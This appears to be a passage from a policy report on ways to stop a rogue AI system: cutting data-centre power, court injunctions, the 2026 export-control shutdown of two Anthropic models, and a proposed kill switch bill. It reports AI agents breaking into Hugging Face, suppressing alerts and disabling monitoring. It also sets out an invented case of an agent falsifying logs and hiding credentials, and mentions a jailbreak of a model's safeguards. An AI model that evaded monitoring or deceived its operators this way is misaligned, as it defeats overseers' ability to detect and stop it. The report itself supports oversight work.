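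On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. The fault caused six drops in voltage, none longer than a tenth of a second. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 connections, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. About 1,260 MW of the demand stayed off the grid for hours, according to Power Magazine. Backup systems at many sites don't switch back to the grid automatically after several faults in quick succession, so staff had to switch them back by hand (Data Center Dynamics, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*).

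The second event was larger and shorter. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on another 230-kilovolt line in the area served by the utility Dominion. About 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM had experienced (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

The comparison with a deliberate power cut isn't perfect, because in both events the grid was still supplying power and the data centres' own equipment switched to backup in response to unstable voltage. In summer 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites Virginia's environment department. That event is closer to a real disconnection. If it is one of the events Colgan and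 colleagues had in mind, it supports their point better than the larger ones do.

In each case, the equipment that companies had installed to protect their customers from blackouts worked. It would also protect a dangerous model from a power cut, even if nobody at the site wanted it to.

### What a sudden cut does to everyone else

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as people are using. When a lot of demand disappears, the surplus makes generators spin faster, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. If it rises too far, power stations disconnect to prevent damage, and the grid can fail.

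In July 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. Voltage was a more immediate problem. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's, the grid first lost 2,970 MW of demand. The voltage then rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW disconnected. Automatic equipment and operators had to bring the voltage down.

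PJM's total demand fell by only 3.8 percent (Utility Dive), but Dominion's area lost about 22 percent of its demand in around a minute. Texas could tolerate less lost demand because its grid is smaller and largely separate from neighbouring grids. ERCOT estimates that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 MW could put the system at risk of failure (Blunt and Hiller, 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*).

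One 100 MW site is no threat on this scale, since it would have been about 0.1 percent of PJM's demand that morning. The danger comes if officials don't know which building to disconnect and try to cut off a whole district. The data centres in Dominion's Loudoun County cluster can together draw about 4,250 MW. Disconnecting them in stages, with the grid operator's help, would be far safer than doing it all at once, but would take longer.

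Other tenants of a shared data centre face a more certain loss. Cutting the grid supply does little for the first day or two, because backup power keeps both their systems and the AI system running. When the backup power runs out, the outage stops the other tenants' systems, which might include a hospital's booking system, along with the rogue agent. If the alarm proves false, restoring service could take hours of manual work.

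### Data centres with their own power plants

A utility can't cut power to a data centre that isn't connected to its grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) says that Amazon is reportedly developing a 7,600 MW off-grid data centre in West Texas that would run on gas, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2,000 MW some 30 miles away. Amazon's site could use more electricity than all the data centres in the Loudoun cluster combined.

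Officials who wanted to stop such a site would have to go to its power plant's operator, which might be the same company that had already refused to switch off the machines. The Texas curtailment rules wouldn't help because they cover only customers connected to the ERCOT grid, and NERC's proposed register also leaves out sites with no grid connection. A site with both a gas plant and a grid connection would be only slightly easier to stop. Losing the grid might reduce its capacity, but a plant fed by a pipeline doesn't run out of fuel after 48 hours.

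Pomerantz opposes off-grid data centres because of their pollution and their effect on other people's electricity bills. He would rather give developers faster grid connections if they accept conditions that benefit all customers. This would also keep more sites on the grid, where a utility could cut or reduce their power, and regulators could ask for emergency shutdown arrangements as one of the conditions.

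### Why keep the option

A large advantage of a power cut over most other measures is that the utility's equipment is outside the data centre and separate from its computers. In the invented cyber operations case, the agent's false logs and hidden credentials would not give it control of the utility. The utility could cut the supply even if the colocation company were unreachable.

Cutting grid power might work faster at some sites than in the two-day example, because not every site can run everything on backup. Texas singles out sites whose backup covers at least half their demand, which implies that lawmakers expected others to have less. If a 100 MW site had generators for only 40 MW, losing the grid would remove 60 percent of its power once the batteries ran down. A large training run would probably stop, but a model serving customers might continue with fewer copies.

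Even a site with full backup power can run only until its diesel runs out, so everyone involved has a deadline. An operator who had ignored several phone calls might become more cooperative once the generators were running and other tenants began asking how long the fuel would last. If responders had already cut the site's network connections, the agent would be confined to the building for the two days the fuel lasted.

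Cutting a data centre's electricity would be a poor first choice, but preparing to do it takes little effort. Utilities could agree with grid operators on how to disconnect a large site safely, and keep an up-to-date record of its backup power and whom to call. They would also need legal authority to disconnect a site when the grid is working normally.

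## Court orders

A utility or data centre company that refuses an official's request to cut off a paying customer will usually obey a judge. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a temporary restraining order is a version that can be issued quickly but lasts only a short time. American courts can issue both without an AI-specific law. But judges can't start a case themselves, so somebody has to choose a defendant, sue and bring evidence.

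### Who sues, and whom

A company has the most obvious claim if an agent has broken into its network. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, and the federal government can sue where a federal law gives it grounds. Campaign groups find it harder to sue because they usually have to show an injury of their own.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI. This should help them meet California's requirement that private plaintiffs have lost money or property. The request concerns new models, so existing ones could stay in service even if the nonprofits won.

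An AI system isn't a legal person, so a plaintiff has to sue the developer, the operator or someone else who controls the machines. That can be difficult when the software acted on its own, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional intrusions, and no human may have intended this one. Claims such as negligence or public nuisance don't require proof that anyone intended the attack.

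California brought a public nuisance claim against OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the AI agents' conduct as the company's own, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

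If nobody knows who is responsible, a plaintiff can sue unnamed defendants and identify them later. Hugging Face could in principle have done this in July, before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

### What the judge has to find

In a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues:

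1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't put right later.
3. The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Federal judges generally apply the same test to temporary restraining orders. State courts have their own versions.

Harm can be irreparable without being dramatic. In June 2026, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Colorado granted an injunction that let a research organisation keep control of a supercomputing centre in Wyoming (*University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation*). Eos' *Judge Blocks NSF from Dismantling* reports that one of the chief harms the judge identified was a brain drain. Hospitals whose systems an AI agent was breaking into should have little trouble showing irreparable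 harm.

The balance of hardships depends on how much the order would stop. *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) reports that a Minnesota county court temporarily halted construction of a data centre development of more than 100 acres in May 2026. That order delays a project, whereas switching off a popular model would immediately hurt customers who had no part in the dispute. A plaintiff has a much better chance of getting an order to stop one account or one copy of a model than one to shut down the whole service.

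The word "likely" is a bigger problem for anyone worried about an improbable catastrophe. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court ruled that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. In the earlier invented calculation, throttling a system was worthwhile if the alarm had a one in 300 chance of being real, which a judge could hardly call likely. Courts are therefore better suited to stopping an attack that has already begun than to acting on a warning about what a model might do.

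### Getting an order within a day

*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints Rule 65, which governs these orders in federal courts. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the defendant if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would happen before the defendant could be heard. The plaintiff's lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify the defendant and explain why the court shouldn't require notice. With a dangerous AI system, one good reason would be that a warning might give someone time to move the weights.

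A no-notice order lasts up to 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, or for longer if the defendant agrees. The court must hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction as soon as possible. The defendant can ask the court to cancel the order on two days' notice or less.

Courts can grant or refuse an emergency order within a day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Association of American Universities v. Department of Defense*, a group of universities sued over cuts to research funding on 16 June 2025 and got a restraining order the next day. In Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), a man asked on 4 March for an order, without notice to OpenAI, to stop the company from altering its language model, and the court filed its refusal the next day.

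| Case | Order sought | Filing to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the Waledac botnet, 2010 | Disable 277 internet domains | Same day | Granted |
| Universities and the Defense Department, 2025 | Block funding cuts | 1 day | Granted |
| Brunell and OpenAI, 2026 | Stop changes to a model | 1 day | Refused |
| Parler and Amazon Web Services, 2021 | Restore hosting | 10 days | Refused |
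| Dutch nonprofit and the chatbot Grok, 2026 | Stop sexual deepfakes | 35 days | Granted |

These times don't include the work before filing and after the decision. Suppose the victims of an attack need 12 hours to trace it to a hosting company and prepare sworn statements, the judge takes 24 hours, and the hosting company takes six hours to check the order and disconnect the machines. The attack would stop after 42 hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so even this fairly optimistic schedule would have prevented only the last 18.

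Rule 65 can also slow a private plaintiff down by requiring security, a sum to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a shutdown cost a developer $5 million a day, two weeks of losses would come to $70 million. Judges have discretion over the amount, and the federal government doesn't have to provide security.

### When an order binds a hosting company

The order must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do or stop doing. An order to "stop the rogue AI" would be too vague. A useful order would list the accounts, machines or network addresses involved and cover any replacements the agent set up.

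An injunction binds the defendant and the defendant's employees, agents and lawyers once they know about it. It also binds anyone else who knows about it and is in "active concert or participation" with them. A hosting company that received the order and then helped its customer, the defendant, move to new servers would probably be bound too.

It is less clear whether an order against a customer also binds a hosting company that only leaves the servers running. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that the company behind Ripoff Report, a complaints website, didn't have to remove defamatory posts after another court had ordered their authors to do so, because the company had done nothing to help the authors since the order. But in 2015 a federal judge in New York held that an order against copies of the music site Grooveshark also bound Cloudflare, which was still helping people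 reach them. To avoid arguing during an emergency about which case is closer, the plaintiff can name the hosting company as a defendant or ask the judge for instructions addressed to it directly.

### Microsoft's orders against botnets

Microsoft has used court orders against botnets since 2010, when it sued the unknown operators of Waledac, which sent spam. A federal judge in Virginia ordered the company that ran the .com registry to disable 277 domains the operators were using. Microsoft had filed the case under seal, so the operators didn't find out until the domains stopped working.

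Microsoft has since used much the same procedure against many other botnets. Its investigators identify the servers and domains that control the network and describe the evidence in sworn statements. The company sues "John Does" under the hacking law, usually adding claims such as trademark infringement and interference with its customers' computers. The judge then orders registries and hosting companies to disable the listed addresses, keep the evidence and not warn the customer. To bind third parties who have done nothing wrong, the orders rely partly on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts require reasonable help in carrying out their decisions. Once the servers are offline, Microsoft tries to notify the defendants, who rarely appear in court, and asks for a longer injunction.

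These cases address a practical difficulty with rogue AI, because the court could act without knowing who was behind the software, as long as it knew which companies were keeping it online. In 2011 US marshals accompanied Microsoft's staff into hosting companies in several American cities to seize the servers behind Rustock, another spam botnet. An order could authorise similar access to a colocation data centre.

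The TrickBot botnet shows how persistent responders have to be. A federal court in Virginia authorised action against it in October 2020. Microsoft initially identified 69 servers worldwide and disabled 62, with help from companies and authorities abroad. TrickBot's operators then tried to bring 59 more online, and Microsoft disabled all but one. Within about two weeks, it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94 percent. TrickBot still survived, and 13 months after the court order its operators helped to revive Emotet.

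An AI agent would in some ways be harder to stop with a court order than a botnet. Cutting off a botnet's control servers leaves most infected machines without new instructions, but a machine running an AI model can generate its own. An order would therefore have to cover the computers running the model as well as the addresses it used to communicate.

A hasty order can also harm many bystanders. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada let Microsoft take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service helps people connect to computers with changing internet addresses. No-IP hadn't known about the case. Criminals used some of the domains, but so did many innocent customers, who lost service when Microsoft's system failed to handle their traffic. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the companies settled.

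### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about how safe the testing was. He brought the claims under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

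Bonta wants an injunction. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says he has asked for binding orders making OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. The state also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, give up profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation by both defendants, 80 incidents would cost only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

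The suit challenges how OpenAI develops and tests models, and it came four months after the break-in ended. News reports mention no request for a temporary restraining order. No ruling had been reported by 23 November, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered Bonta's newsletter about the case.

OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to stronger safeguards and the detailed reports published since July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those changes could help OpenAI argue that an injunction is unnecessary. But an injunction would let a judge punish OpenAI for abandoning the changes, which a company's promise would not.

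According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida filed a suit on 1 June 2026 seeking an injunction and other remedies over alleged dangers of ChatGPT, which is already in public use.

### When the companies refuse

Colgan and colleagues are probably right that the courts are the realistic route in the United States when companies refuse to act. A judge can legally require a reluctant company to disconnect its customer, and the botnet cases provide a model that lawyers already understand. A judge can grant such an order in a day, but the route is much less dependable than that speed suggests.

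The first difficulty is getting reliable evidence. In the invented cyber operations case, the agent gives its operator false logs, so the firm could honestly swear in court that nothing was wrong, and the judge might believe it. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Judges would need records the agent couldn't tamper with, such as the victims' own logs or traffic data from network carriers.

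The developer may also hold the best evidence and be unwilling to share it. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued 47 days later, complaining that the company had supplied mostly public information and redacted messages. The nonprofits have even less access, and the introduction to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on news reports and the companies' own public warnings. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (2026) wants companies to be required to report incidents and officials to have the power to investigate serious ones. Such reports would give courts evidence before the next emergency. Judges can keep trade secrets out of the public file, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to withhold them.

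Someone then has to carry out the order. A company that disobeys can face fines for contempt of court, and its managers can go to jail, but neither penalty immediately shuts down the machines. Under Rule 70, if a party fails to carry out a specific act that a judgment requires, the court can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. The appointed person would still need to find the right machines and gain access to them. Colgan and colleagues add that an AI agent might compromise the computer systems people would use to carry out a shutdown order.

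A foreign operator with no staff or property in the United States may ignore an American judge. The court could still order American companies to stop providing the operator with domains, cloud services or network connections. That would limit what the agent could reach, but a copy on the operator's own machines would keep running.

### What independent review adds

A judge has no stake in the developer's revenue or in a rival's product, and has to give reasons that a higher court can examine. Judges can also test an official's account of a danger. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the government claimed to fear that the company might disrupt military operations. The court noted that officials had never raised this fear during the negotiations, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*.

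This protection is weaker at the start of a no-notice case, when the judge hears only one side. But a mistake is still easier to correct than it was for the Google Cloud customer whose appeal went unanswered, because the order has a 14-day limit and its target can challenge it within two days.

If investigators haven't finished when the order expires, the defendant may be free to restart the system, so plaintiffs would have to begin preparing for the full hearing almost as soon as the machines were switched off.

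### An order against Grok in Amsterdam

A Dutch court has gone further than the American cases by restricting an AI system already in public use. Offlimits, a nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, wanted to stop Grok from producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the group went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

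Offlimits used summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent disputes. It filed on 19 February 2026, the court heard both sides on 12 March, and the judge ruled on 26 March. Dutch law let Offlimits sue to protect other people's interests, so it didn't need to be a victim itself.

Grok's owners said in a letter dated 6 March that their safeguards prevented such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). This evidence was unusually simple, and the judge could see that the assurances were unreliable without understanding how the model worked. A hidden agent with false logs would be much harder to expose this way.

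The order is also graded. It bans Grok from digitally undressing people without their explicit consent if they live in the Netherlands, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) explains that the social network X must also stop offering Grok on its platform for as long as people can use it to create the illegal content. Grok's owners can therefore keep the rest of the service running if they fix the fault.

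The judge's order covered two American companies as well as X's Irish subsidiary, partly because the case involved the personal data of Dutch residents. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to a maximum of €10 million after 100 days. A large AI company could afford that. An American judge could keep raising a fine for contempt until the company complied.

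## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours and without going to court. The Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

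### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, but the government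 acted only against Anthropic's.

The times below come from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date and Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrived |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models were offline |
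| 26 June | The department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The 90-minute deadline came from the phone call, and both models were still running when it passed. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

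The letter took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic shut both models down about four hours and 40 minutes after receiving the letter and nine hours after the call. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its own test runs.

Getting the models back took 19 days. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because officials were able to check the list of organisations using it, which they couldn't do for the general public.

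### What the letter required

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau doesn't have to consult the public first. It has often sent such letters to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed this letter and didn't need to (S&P Global). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

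Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick didn't order a shutdown. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans and applied for licences for everyone else, but only if it could have checked every user's nationality that evening.

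The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country, since people can take what they learn home. The rule covers a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa but not a Canadian colleague with permanent US residence. Because Anthropic employs foreign nationals, the order also cut some of its own staff off from the models.

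Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

### Whether using a model is an export

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order had a "facially plausible" legal framework. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered three things that the government might be trying to control:

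- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. It could also shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the fault.
- Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to carry out a cyberattack. To justify banning all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.
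- Access to the running model is the most doubtful candidate, because export law has not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it covered the models themselves, not particular answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that letting someone use Fable 5 probably doesn't "release" any technology, because the user sees only the replies. The government could respond that a rival can train its own model on huge numbers of those replies, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though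 engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that standard, the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't make access an export.

The bureau's own past advice also counts against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website. The law firm also found that one of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The other ground was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military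 intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power before.

Officials probably used export control, an awkward tool for the purpose, because they had nothing better. Christakis points out in *The Anthropic episode* that they first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, Americans included, and that no law gave them a quick way to compel this. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software as a regulator can recall a drug. Export control was available immediately, but it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so the order did too.

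No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and the critics seem to have the better argument on the question of access. These doubts made little difference at the time, because Anthropic obeyed within five hours and the lawsuit came 11 days later.

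### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials gave two reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. In public, officials mostly cited the bypass. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware). A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. Kessler later testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own evaluation of the risk.

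The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This history might explain why officials were unwilling to wait, but it also made the order look like retaliation.

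Anthropic called the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the company had seen evidence of only a few simple, previously known software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account after two weeks of joint review with the government, reported that Fable 5 had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. It also reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

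Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading.

The government had a more general reason to worry. An official told Axios that other developers' models weren't national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, the particular flaws Amazon reported mattered less than the discovery that someone could get past the safeguards on a model exceptionally good at hacking, since a small gap might lead to a larger one. Yet government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a bypass that would unlock a wide range of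 hacking abilities, and none had found one. Amazon's report was a good reason to demand a prompt repair but weak evidence of an emergency.

Some people outside the government still thought its concern was legitimate. McGuire said the national security risks were real, though he criticised the handling as ad hoc and didn't know whether this flaw needed fixing within half a day. Christakis thinks European authorities would also have felt pressure to act on a credible warning like this one, but he doesn't defend the secrecy or the 90-minute deadline.

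### What stopped and what kept running

The order was directed at foreigners, but it cut off every American user as well. It was also a poor way to stop criminals, since it covered a French or Canadian engineer protecting a hospital but not an American who wanted to misuse Fable 5. Politicians across Europe took it as proof that Washington could switch off technology they depended on. Christakis thinks they misread it, because Americans lost the models too, but he agrees that the dependence is real. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones.

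Cyber defenders lost a tool they valued. The organisations using Mythos 5 had it for three days before the shutdown, and the first of them waited two weeks to get it back. By 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories also argued that these models weren't uniquely good at finding flaws. This weakens their complaint, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders lost fairly little by switching to them for a few weeks.

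Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online, so the order did far less collateral damage than closing a data centre or suspending the company's cloud accounts would have. But if Anthropic was right that those models could do everything in Amazon's report, attackers could have switched to them, and the order would have prevented very little harm. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain for this reason.

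The shutdown was fast in large part because of the kind of company that received the letter. Lutnick had the authority to give the order, but nobody in his department could have switched the models off, because Anthropic controlled access to both. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a lot to lose from criminal penalties. It complied while saying publicly that it disagreed. A thief with a stolen copy of the weights would have ignored the letter, and a developer in China would probably have done the same.

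The eventual fix was much narrower than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, to recognise the reported bypass. It blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic could perhaps have sent a broader range of security questions to the older model on 12 June, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else while engineers built the more precise filter. The public accounts don't mention anyone proposing this.

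### No published standard

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Developers could not have found the answers to these three questions in any public rule.

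Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". If the government is going to switch models on and off, he wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so under a clear and fair law. The company concedes that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

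Lutnick relaxed the controls but reserved the right, in the letter of 26 June, to change the list of approved Mythos 5 users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Other developers had reason to pay attention. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their frontier models before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme. DW reported that by the end of June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so without needing a letter, starting with a small group whose names it shared with officials.

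## Laws that would let officials order a graded shutdown

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because no American law clearly lets officials make a company slow or stop a dangerous model. The main attempt to create that power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

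### What companies would have to be able to do

The Department of Homeland Security would run the scheme through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would work out the detailed rules. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, those rules would have to make covered companies keep four technical abilities:

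- stopping inference
- ending users' access
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department thinks might cause an incident, break the law or violate the terms of service
- shutting the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference, so CISA would have to settle that.

CISA would also have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" for cases where there was evidence of a credible risk. The phrase echoes the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. A company might reduce the speed of inference, the number of users or the computing power available to the system. It might disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter a great deal to a hospital. CISA would have to take into account the risk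 of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill's text is weaker, because throttling is not among the four compulsory abilities and CISA could consider the graded framework and then decide not to require it. In that case, a company might have little more than an off switch, and officials would have to choose between a costly shutdown and doing nothing.

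The bill also would not require companies to run drills or otherwise show in advance that the switch works. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and it would check compliance after an order. The bill excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would let a company escape a fine if its off switch failed during an emergency and it repaired the switch three weeks later. Congress probably meant the clause for minor faults and could easily limit it to those.

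### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would decide whether a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order the company to take action proportionate to the incident. That wording is broad enough to include throttling, if the company has the means to do it.

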